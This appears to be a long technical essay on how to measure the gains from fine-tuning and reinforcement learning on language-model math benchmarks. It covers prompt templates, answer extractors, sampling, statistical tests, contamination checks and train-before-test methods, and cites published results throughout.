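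Training on wrong answers lowered the average score by only 3.2 points. This may overstate the harm, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average, and three of those problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points. A model can't learn arithmetic from solutions in which most digits are random, so it must have relied on arithmetic it could already do. When every digit was random, the model presumably learned to write random digits, and its score collapsed.

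Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain, even though each step still made sense by itself. The model trained on shuffled steps wrote long responses full of words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", and over 92% of its responses began with such a word, before there was anything to reconsider. Imitating the wording of careful reasoning was therefore not enough. Each step also had to follow from the one before, which is a much more demanding pattern than marking the final answer with a box or a row of hash signs.

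This still doesn't show that well-ordered solutions taught the model something new. Training on four of the damaged datasets lowered the model's average score, though shuffling the steps lowered it by only 0.6 points. Bad data can therefore disrupt reasoning that a model already has. Li and colleagues also compared SFT with repeated sampling on OlympiadBench, one of the four tests. Fine-tuned models did about as well as their starting models with a perfect judge picking the best of 2 to 16 samples. For problems solved only after several samples, the starting model could already find a solution, but not consistently.

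Written steps can also help without being valid reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports on models trained from scratch on problems with formally checkable solutions. Models whose training steps had nothing to do with the problem performed about as well as those trained on correct steps, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. These models had no earlier habit to bring out, so they learned the task from this training. But the steps they wrote before the answer can't have been the working a reader would take them for.

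### What would decide between them

The argument that fine-tuning elicits an existing habit rests on how little the base model sometimes needs to reason in steps. PaLM-2 Large scored higher when asked for steps than its tuned version did without being asked, so fine-tuning can't have been necessary for most of those problems. Work on reinforcement learning also supports this. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* builds on evidence that training a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal state, can match training the whole model.

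One reason to think SFT teaches a new ability is that steps help only if they are right. Suppose two models write ten steps in the same style, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve about 35% of the problems (0.9¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve about 90%. If SFT makes each step more reliable, it can more than double the score without changing the style.

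Takanami and Pehlevan show that worked steps can teach a procedure to a model that starts without one, though their model is far simpler than a language model. It learns to imitate single steps of gradient descent, a method that solves a fitting problem through repeated small corrections. It then has to continue for more steps than its training examples contained. When each problem has at least as many data points as unknowns, the theory says that the model learns the correct procedure if

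(M / D) × (K − 1) > 1

where M is the number of training problems, D the number of unknowns and K the number of steps shown per problem. With 100 unknowns and five steps per problem, it needs more than 25 problems. If there are fewer data points than unknowns, it needs more training, and adding examples can at first make long runs worse.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by making the base model and the tuned model write the same way. Both could begin with "To find the total cost", or be given the same long examples, with a lenient grader scoring their answers. If the gap disappears, SFT mostly taught a habit. The evaluator could also give both models the same correct first half of a solution and count how often the next step is right. A higher count for the tuned model would be evidence of skill. To check that a model uses its steps at all, the evaluator could wait until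 it has written the discount in Kylar's problem, then change that number from 16 to 10. A model that relies on its written steps should then answer 70.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, come closest to such a test. They let a base model write the solution while a tuned model indicates when to use a particular kind of reasoning, such as checking a result. At those points, they add a steering vector that pushes the base model towards that kind of reasoning. They then measure how much of the gap between the base and tuned models this closes. Two of their comparisons start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and use GSM8K:

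| Training of the tuned model | Base | Steered base | Tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| SFT on a stronger model's solutions | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |

Across three sets of math problems, steering closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four trained by SFT. A language model graded all the answers, so missing answer boxes are unlikely to explain the difference. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught the models when to use reasoning they could already do, while SFT also taught new kinds of reasoning.

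This is the best evidence here that SFT on long solutions can add a skill, but it is indirect. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find the right vectors for the SFT models. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* shows how that could happen. A vector computed from a base model's activity made the reasoning-tuned version backtrack, or go back and reconsider its work, but did not do this in the base model. The base model already contained something related to backtracking, but an experiment that steers only the base model would miss it because training changed how the model used it.

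Steering closed almost none of the gap for the two smallest SFT pairs, but about 15% to 20% for those with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models are already capable of more of the reasoning in the training solutions. If so, the same SFT data could teach a small model a new skill but mostly bring out an existing one in a large model.

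## Scoring the base model fairly and dividing up the gain

A gain from training is the difference between two scores, so an error in the base model's score distorts it as much as an error in the tuned model's. If faults in prompting, sampling and scoring cost the base model b points and the tuned model t points, then

measured gain = gain without the faults + (b − t)

Scoring faults cancel out when both models lose the same number of points to them. Often the losses differ, because training tends to fit a model to the evaluator's prompt and extractor. The trained model's loss, t, is then close to zero, and nearly all of the base model's loss, b, looks like improvement. The best-documented cases come from reinforcement learning, but the same arithmetic applies to SFT.

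### Reinforcement learning measured from a low start

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, most of which reported surprisingly large gains in reasoning. Most of the papers reported a much lower score before training than the model's developers or a standardised evaluation had found. Some of the trained models even scored lower than the untrained ones had in those other evaluations. The essay argues that better prompts, better parsing of answers and suitable sampling settings could have produced the same improvements without training.

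In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specialises in mathematics. Its MATH-500 score rose by 28.8 points when they rewarded correct answers, 21.4 when they gave rewards at random, and 16.4 when they rewarded format alone, meaning any answer in a box. They later revised the gains to 29.1 points for correct answers and 13.8 for format.

Their score for the model before training was about 49%, and the format reward raised it to about 66%, or 63% with the revised figure. But Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3% for the same base model without further training. Compared with that score, the format reward adds almost nothing, and rewarding correct answers adds about 14 points instead of about 29.

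Comparing scores from two different set-ups is risky, though, because the set-up that gave the base model 15 more points might also have raised the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not rerun the models. They ask researchers to release their trained models and every individual output so that others can run such checks.

The random rewards are harder to explain, since they raised the model's score to about 71%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, notes that these gains did not carry over to Llama and OLMo2 models and mostly disappeared on AIME 2025. It lists three competing explanations. The training algorithm limits how far one update can change a token's probability, and this limit may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The model may instead have seen the test problems before,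 or it may have been strong enough to improve with almost any reward. The question is still open, but none of these explanations requires the model to have learned new mathematics from random rewards.

### How the prompt template sets the starting score

Part of the difference between 49% and 64% may come from the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models with four kinds of prompt. The R1 template presents the problem in a conversation between a user and an assistant, and asks for the reasoning and answer in separate tags. The Qwen template is a chat format that asks for a boxed answer. The averages in the table cover five math tests, including MATH-500.

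| Prompt | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| The problem alone | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |

The larger model scored from 0% to 69% on the same 500 problems. Its 50.6% with the Qwen template is close to the 49% that Shao and colleagues started from. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that, without any training, a meaningless prompt raised this model's score by 19.4 points over the default Qwen prompt, nearly as much as the random rewards did.

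No single template is fair to every base model. Liu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer when given only the problem, but the Llama and DeepSeek models tried more often with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had trained their base models on questions joined directly to answers, which would already have given them some of the effect of SFT. The best prompt for a single model can also depend on the test. On MATH-500, the larger Qwen model did better with four worked examples than with the Qwen template, but on AIME 2024 it scored 3.3% with the examples and 16.7% with the template.

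Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning, using the R1 template, the Qwen template or no template. Given a suitable set of training problems, all three versions averaged about 40%. The base model had averaged 7.9% with the R1 template and 33.1% with no template, so the gain was about 32 points in the first case and about 7 in the second. The difference between these gains comes almost entirely from how badly the R1 template suited the base model.

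### Running the models again in one set-up

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran all their models with the same software and hardware, gave each one suitable sampling settings, and used an extractor that recognises equivalent expressions. Three models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the score by 12 to 15 points from the base model's 64.3%, about half the gain that Shao and colleagues had reported for correct rewards.

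A gain can also be too large because the trained model's score is too high. The developers of Open-RS3, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, and Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured 30.9%. Open-RS3's starting model scored 28.7%, so hardly any gain remains. Scores on tests as small as AIME 2024 varied by 5 to 15 points with the random seed alone. Standardising the evaluation doesn't always lower a score. Tu and colleagues measured 85.7% for one model on another competition set, where its developers had reported 79.3%.

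Gains from SFT held up better. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had gone through further SFT on worked solutions. For one of them, OpenThinker, this training raised the MATH-500 score from 77.1% to 88.3% and the AIME 2025 score from 7.3% to 26.0%. The starting model was already tuned to answer questions, so it probably had less to gain from a better output format than a base model would.

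Even a standardised set-up can be unfair to a particular model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose base model, scored only 3.3% on MATH-500 in this evaluation, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. When Lyu tested the same base model, nearly all its outputs ran to the token limit, and his lenient extractor could not extract answers from enough of them for a comparison. Part of the 54-point gap may therefore come from the base model's failure to stop generating text.

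### Sixteen models with 20 attempts per problem

Base models can look much better when researchers make an effort to bring out what they can do. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their developers' instruction-tuned versions, whose training may include reinforcement learning as well as SFT. The 16 models range from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. These are their pass@20 scores on GSM8K:

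| Model | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, eight examples | Tuned, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM 3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
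| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

The base model outscores the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs with zero-shot prompts, by as much as 32.7 points. With eight worked examples in the prompt, each leads in four pairs, and the gaps are much smaller.

The tuned models' low zero-shot scores seem more likely to come from a fault in the evaluation, though Munjal and colleagues suggest that the models rely on particular prompting patterns more than on reasoning. With zero-shot prompts, the tuned Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored lower than the tuned Qwen3-0.6B. Four tuned models of very different sizes scored between 67% and 70% without examples and above 95% with them. A shared problem with the prompt or the extractor would explain this better than a shared weakness in grade-school arithmetic.

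Munjal and colleagues also sampled the base and tuned models differently. For the base models, they used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each response with a different first token. For the tuned models, they drew 20 ordinary samples at a temperature of 0.05. That temperature raises each token's probability to the 20th power before rescaling. If the two likeliest tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the sampler picks the less likely one only about once in 3,300 times. A tuned model's 20 responses must therefore have been nearly identical, while the base model made 20 different attempts.

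The prompts and answer extraction differed too. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, and a program repaired any broken JSON. For the base models, a small language model extracted the first final answer from the text, whatever its format. Munjal and colleagues left a comparison with identical sampling to future work. Their results show how well base models can do with good elicitation, but not that tuning made the models worse. The same limit applies to MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, where the base model led in six of the eight pairs with zero-shot prompts.

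The choice of grader made a large difference on MATH-500. With a standard grader, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 88.8% and the tuned version 78.0%, a gap of 10.8 points. With Math-Verify, the scores were 85.2% and 84.4%, a gap of only 0.8 points. Math-Verify raised the tuned model's score but lowered the base model's, so it wasn't simply more lenient. Munjal and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that Math-Verify had failed to match two ways of typesetting the fraction 1/4. Other gaps remained after the change of grader. The tuned version of Llama 3 3B led its base model by 38.2 points with the standard grader and by 30.6 with Math-Verify.

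### A procedure for comparing the two models

The evaluator should save every prompt, every full response, the sampling settings, and the scoring program. Saved responses are easy to rescore, and other researchers can check them later.

Both models' responses then need scoring with a strict extractor and a lenient one. Lyu shows how much the choice of extractor can matter, using outputs on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, from a Qwen2.5-7B model trained by reinforcement learning. The measured gain over the base model was 30.6 points with extractors that read only boxes, 1.0 with one that also read letters in the text, and 9.8 with Lyu's own lenient extractor. An extractor that looked for a line beginning "Answer:" showed a loss of 1.8 points.

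Recording how often the extractor finds an answer also helps. Lyu includes a pair of models in his main result only if his lenient extractor can read at least half of each model's outputs and the two rates are within 20 points of each other. Even then, the extractor may favour one model. In about a tenth of the responses, independent language models found an answer that his extractor had missed, and these answers were more often correct when they came from the trained models. For code, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, 2026) built an extractor that tries several methods and records which one it used. This helps to separate formatting failures from wrong programs.

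Both models should get few-shot prompts as well as zero-shot ones, because worked examples help some base models and hurt others. In the GSM8K results above, worked examples raised the Llama 3 3B base model's score by 17 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by almost 5. One fair approach is to try the same list of prompts and temperatures on both models, choose the best combination for each on a separate set of problems, and then run the test. Both models also need the same number of samples per problem and enough tokens to finish their answers.

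A person should then read a random sample of each model's failures without knowing which model wrote them. The reader can sort them into correct answers that the extractor missed, responses cut off at the token limit, responses with no answer, and wrong answers. For code, the reader also needs to separate failures caused by stray text or missing lines from those caused by mistakes in the program's logic.

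The evaluator should also compare the models problem by problem, because an average doesn't show which problems changed. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, using 300 problems from each of two math benchmarks. In each of the four comparisons, the trained model solved 11 to 68 problems that its base model had failed, but failed 6 to 24 that the base model had solved. Given 200 samples, the base model solved each of the newly solved problems at least once. When both models received the base model's prompt, only about 41% to 50% of the improvement remained.

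A related check is to compare accuracy on the questions that both models answered. Tu and colleagues did this on a set of factual questions for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a Qwen2.5 model of the same size that had gone through SFT on reasoning. The SFT model left only 102 questions without a readable answer, while the Instruct model left 1,136. But on the questions both answered, the SFT model was no more accurate, scoring 10.5% against the Instruct model's 12.5%.

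The result needs a measure of uncertainty. When two models answer the same problems, only the problems on which they differ affect the gain. Suppose the tuned model solves g problems that the base model fails, and fails l problems that the base model solves. McNemar's test, which Jadhav and colleagues use to compare prompts, calculates

(g − l)² / (g + l)

If the models were equally good, this value would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The test doesn't measure how much a score varies between runs, so the evaluator also needs several random seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for small benchmarks.

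### An invented example

Suppose a base model and its fine-tuned version answer the same 500 math problems. All the scores in this example are invented.

| Prompt and extractor | Base model | Tuned model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, strict | 30 | 66 | 36 |
| Zero-shot, lenient | 52 | 68 | 16 |
| Few-shot, lenient | 60 | 68 | 8 |

The lenient extractor adds 22 points to the base model's score and 2 to the tuned model's, which shrinks the gap between them from 36 points to 16. Both models' responses are the same as before, so the other 20 points came from output format. Unlike the split by boxed and unboxed answers, this comparison counts the base model's correct answers outside a box.

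Few-shot prompts then add 8 points to the base model's score and none to the tuned model's. Because the base model writes new responses to these prompts, these 8 points mostly reflect elicitation. Some may still come from format, for instance if the examples stop the model from running on in a way that made even the lenient extractor fail. The remaining 8 points of the gain from fine-tuning are unexplained.

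The split would look different if the evaluator had changed the prompt first. The worked examples in a few-shot prompt show a model how to mark its answer as well as how to reason, so the strict extractor might give the base model 58 and the tuned model 67. Changing the prompt would then reduce the gain from 36 to 9, and changing the extractor would reduce it from 9 to 8.

| Order of changes | Points removed by the extractor | Points removed by the prompt | Points left |
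|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor, then prompt | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Prompt, then extractor | 1 | 27 | 8 |

Changing the extractor and changing the prompt fix many of the same missing markers, so whichever comes first gets most of the credit. Averaging the two orders would assign 10.5 points to the extractor and 17.5 to the prompt, but reporting the scores for all four combinations is more informative. Output format is easier to separate from elicitation if the extractor is changed first, because rescoring does not change the responses. The remainder is 8 points in either order, since both end with the same prompt and extractor.

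An evaluator also can't assume that the effects of separate prompt changes will add up. Jadhav and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval+, where it scored 73.8% with a plain prompt. They then asked for the answer in JSON, gave the model the role of an expert programmer, and stressed the importance of the task. Based on the sum of their separate effects, the three changes should have raised the score to 85.4%, but the model scored only 73.2% with all three together. Two GPT-4.1 models showed no consistent effect of this kind.

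### What the remaining 8 points could be

In the invented example, 8 points is a net gain of 40 problems. Suppose the tuned model solved 65 problems that the base model had failed, and failed 25 that the base model had solved. McNemar's formula gives (65 − 25)² / (65 + 25), or about 17.8, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 12 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 problems and the same percentages, the tuned model would have gained 13 problems and lost 5. The formula would then give about 3.6, which is too low to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

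The lenient extractor may still have missed correct answers. If the evaluator reads 50 of the base model's 200 failures and finds 5 correct answers, about 20 of the 200 were probably correct. Counting them would add 4 points to the base model's score, though with such a small sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 8.5 points. If the extractor missed hardly any of the tuned model's correct answers, the base model's missed answers could account for all of the remaining gain.

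The base model might also do better with a prompt or sampling method that the evaluator hasn't tried. Li and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly affected problems that the base model could already solve fairly often. Of the problems where the base model's usual answer was wrong but more than 35% of its samples were correct, the trained model solved between 85% and 92%. Such gains make a model more reliable but don't show that it can solve new kinds of problem.

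Memorisation is another possibility, because the training data may contain the test problems or close copies of them. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the missing text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In a similar test, Tu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem. It reached the correct final answer on 58.0% of MATH-500 problems but on none from AIME 2025, which is newer. The zero is weak evidence of memorisation by itself, since Hochlehnert and colleagues found that this model solved only 8.7% of AIME 2025 even with the complete problems. Reconstructing the missing words of a problem is stronger evidence that a model has seen it before.

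New or altered problems can help test for memorisation, but they need a reliable grader too. Munjal and colleagues used Math-Perturb Hard, which changes MATH problems so that the usual solution no longer works. With the standard grader, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 78.0% on MATH-500 and 39.8% on the altered problems. With Math-Verify, it scored 84.4% and 68.1%, so the apparent drop was less than half as large. A tuned model may also have had more practice with the type of task being tested. Evaluators can check for this by giving the base and tuned models the same training before the test.

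The 8 points could also understate what the tuned model learned. It solved 65 problems that the base model failed, although the net gain was 40. The worked examples may have shown the base model part of a method that the tuned model can use without them.

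## Giving every model the same training before the test

If two models have had different amounts of practice with a kind of test, an evaluator can give both the same practice and then compare them. Researchers call this train-before-test. Correcting the prompt and the extractor takes less work, but it removes only the faults that the evaluator knows about. Training can remove several faults at once, because a model learns from the same worked examples to write out its steps, mark its answer and stop after it. The model can also learn mathematics from these examples, which makes the result harder to interpret.

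In the 2010s, researchers normally fine-tuned every model on the same task data before comparing them. Few-shot prompts became the usual substitute after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) returned to the older practice to address what they call training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a benchmark's task to choose training data. A developer might, for instance, add thousands of new word problems whose solutions end with four hash signs. This differs from contamination, in which the test problems themselves get into the training data.

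The developers of Qwen 1.5 included instruction data in pre-training, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like questions and answers. Meta chose the mix of training data for Llama 3 by checking how different mixes affected benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard any of this as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

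### Newer and older base models on GSM8K

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided them at November 2023, because technical reports began to mention these practices at about that time. To compare newer and older models fairly, they had to allow for differences in computing power, so they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

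A is a model's accuracy and C is its pre-training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Accuracy stays at the random-guessing level, r, until log C reaches the threshold cₑ, then rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. ε is noise.

On GSM8K, θ was 0.191, an advantage of 19.1 points for the newer models. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on about 600,000 math examples, in three passes through the data, and tested them again. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant. The same happened on MMLU, where the gap shrank from 7.3 points to 0.5 after training on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks.

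In a second analysis of the GSM8K scores after training, the estimated advantage of newer models was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, which is compatible with a true difference of up to about 6 points in either direction.

The researchers also tested whether the method removes an advantage whose cause they knew. Using only the older models, they fine-tuned copies of the larger ones on the math data once. This gave the copies an advantage of 22.3 points over the originals on GSM8K, similar to the gap between newer and older models. When they then gave both groups the same further training, the advantage nearly disappeared.

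| Comparison on GSM8K | Gap before shared training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without math fine-tuning | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older chat models (36 models) | 15.4 | 2.7 |

After the shared training, models with more pre-training compute still scored higher, and compute explained nearly all the remaining variation between the 56 base models.

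The method worked less well on the hardest problems in MATH (Level 5). The newer models led by 1.6 points on these problems before the training and by 1.3 after it, and the difference remained significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that these problems contain much more LaTeX than their training data did. If that is the reason, shared training has to resemble the test closely to remove a difference in preparation. The newer models may also simply be better at hard problems.

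### Do benchmarks agree on which model is better?

Fine-tuning also changes how models rank against each other. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 base and instruction-tuned models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model separately on each benchmark's training data. They reasoned that rankings conflict across benchmarks partly because models are unequally prepared, so equal preparation should make the rankings more alike.

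They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For two rankings of the same models,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The value is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before training and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two math benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

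Worked examples in the prompt had part of the same effect. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had an average agreement of 0.23 with the other benchmarks when the models saw no examples. Five examples raised it to 0.44, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.74.

However, the study provides little evidence about stop rules and answer markers. On 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the scorer compares the probabilities the model gives to a few possible answers, so it needs neither a stop rule nor an extractor. Only GSM8K and NQ-Open require the model to write an answer, and none of the benchmarks tests code.

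Zhang and colleagues say the method measures a model's potential, meaning the performance it can reach after adaptation. They still recommend testing models as released to find out how well they work without further training. On their public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, they compare choosing a model to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for a test and a stronger one who came unprepared. The better choice depends on whether you intend to train the model yourself.

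### One labelled example and a majority vote

Many benchmarks have no training set, and different training data can lead to different scores. In March 2026, Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, proposed a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs almost no labelled data. They call it test-time reinforcement learning alignment. On MATH-500, it works as follows:

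1. The researchers pick one of the easiest problems at random. The model writes 32 responses to it, and a program rewards those with the correct final answer. Repeating this 100 times teaches the model what kind of response the test requires.
2. The model then answers the other test questions, again 32 times each, without access to the correct answers. For each question, the program takes the most common answer as if it were correct and rewards the responses that gave it. This stage lasts for 300 steps of four questions each.
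3. The researchers compare the model's final answers with the reference answers and report the average accuracy over 32 responses per question.

Suppose a model answers the Natalia problem 32 times and writes 72 in 15 responses, 96 in 10 and other numbers in the remaining 7. The second stage rewards the 15 responses with 72 because it is the most common answer, so the model becomes more likely to give the right answer. If 96 had been the most common, the same procedure would have made the model more likely to give that wrong answer.

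The first stage matters because a model can also win every vote by always giving the same answer. When Wang and Heckel skipped that stage on MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark in which the model chooses between four diagnoses, a small Qwen model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. On MATH-500, the second stage worked without the first, but using both gave a better score.

Wang and Heckel applied the method to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other teams had trained from it. Most of these teams had used reinforcement learning, sometimes combined with SFT. In published scores, the trained models beat the base model by 27.07 points on average. After every model went through the two stages, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the trained ones.

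DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead. It did so even though Wang and Heckel limited responses to 3,072 tokens, which leaves little room for the long solutions such models tend to write. They conclude that this kind of SFT, known as distillation, can add reasoning ability. Their main finding therefore mostly concerns reinforcement learning, and the clearest exception to it comes from SFT.

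The 27-point starting gap is probably overstated. Wang and Heckel took the scores from previous papers instead of measuring them, and this base model's score depends heavily on the prompt template, as described earlier. A better prompt might therefore have closed part of the gap without any training.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters raises the same problem. These are its MATH-500 scores, with those of a version trained by reinforcement learning:

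| Model | Published score | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Gap | 49.4 | 5.8 |

The gap shrank mainly because the base model gained 40 points. The trained model also lost almost 4 points, either because the extra training harmed it or because the two columns come from different set-ups.

Training on the test questions could cause overfitting, even without the answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel split MATH-500 into two halves of 250 problems, trained 11 models on one half, and tested them on both. The models scored nearly the same on both halves, so they had not just settled on answers to particular questions. The check doesn't rule out that they became better at competition mathematics, because both halves contain the same kind of problem.

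The method is also faster than SFT on a large dataset. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, a normal GSM8K test took 19 minutes. Adding the two stages brought the total to about two hours, while adding SFT on the kind of data Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used brought it to more than ten hours. Wang and Heckel warn that their method doesn't suit code, because two correct programs can look quite different, so a majority vote doesn't reliably identify a correct one.

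### What equal scores after training can show

Suppose one base model can calculate percentages and another can't. Both then train on the same 600,000 math examples, many of which involve percentages, and afterwards both score 60%. The training may have taught the second model to calculate percentages, so the equal scores don't show that the models were equally able before. A large dataset can teach this much, since the network that Hassid and colleagues trained from random weights learned all its mathematics from SFT.

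The GSM8K results suggest that the shared training taught more than output format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model five worked examples in the prompt, which should already have shown it how to mark the answer. They also measured how the compute threshold cₑ changed for the older models as training went on:

| Math examples seen | Pre-training compute at which GSM8K scores begin to rise (operations) |
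|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 × 10²² |
| 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ |
| 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

As the number of training examples rose from 64,000 to 320,000, the threshold fell by more than two-thirds. A model shouldn't need that many examples to learn to write four hash signs or to stop after the answer. The later examples more likely made the models better at working through word problems.

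This doesn't contradict Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' claim that newer models did better because they had trained more on the test task. Such training can produce a real ability. A model that learned to solve word problems from instruction data during pre-training does solve more of them, and someone who uses it without further training benefits from that. Older models could catch up after a modest amount of shared training, but this doesn't show that they could already solve the problems beforehand.

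The same paper has better evidence about format, but it comes from multiple-choice tests. On two of these, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this scoring. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so better knowledge of the answers can't explain the lead. After every model received the same training on other multiple-choice questions, the gaps fell to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

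The reverse happened on MMLU, where the newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to less than 1 when the researchers stopped listing the answer options. GSM8K has no answer options, so the same test isn't possible there.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also checked whether their training settings had favored older models. On MMLU, they gave the newer models an advantage by choosing the best of five learning rates for each. The newer models' estimated lead moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

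They also tested how closely fine-tuned older models resemble newer ones. A classifier given only a model's pre-training compute and GSM8K score distinguished newer models from older ones with 73.9% accuracy. After the older models had trained on 64,000 math examples, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, barely better than guessing. Task training is therefore enough to produce a gap like the one between newer and older models, although this doesn't prove that it caused that gap.

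Their causal argument assumes saturation, meaning that after enough shared practice, earlier practice no longer makes a difference. They say there is some evidence for this because the older models caught up. This reasoning is partly circular, because they use the closing of the gap to support the same assumption they need to explain why it closed.

Zhang and colleagues considered whether fine-tuning might have created the agreement between benchmarks. They ranked the models before fine-tuning by how well each predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. For base models, this ranking agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), so the order was largely present before the training. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51). Rankings also don't measure how large the differences between models were.

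### Does the choice of training data matter?

If shared SFT only made models familiar with a test, any reasonable set of worked solutions should give about the same score. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points across the datasets. With their own method, accuracy varied by less than 1 point across three choices of the labelled example.

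The 16 points show that a score after SFT depends partly on the training data. But Wang and Heckel tried the four datasets on only one model, so the result doesn't show that the comparison between models is unreliable. If a dataset raised or lowered every model's score by the same amount, the gaps between models would stay the same. Scores may also vary less between larger datasets than between samples of 1,000.

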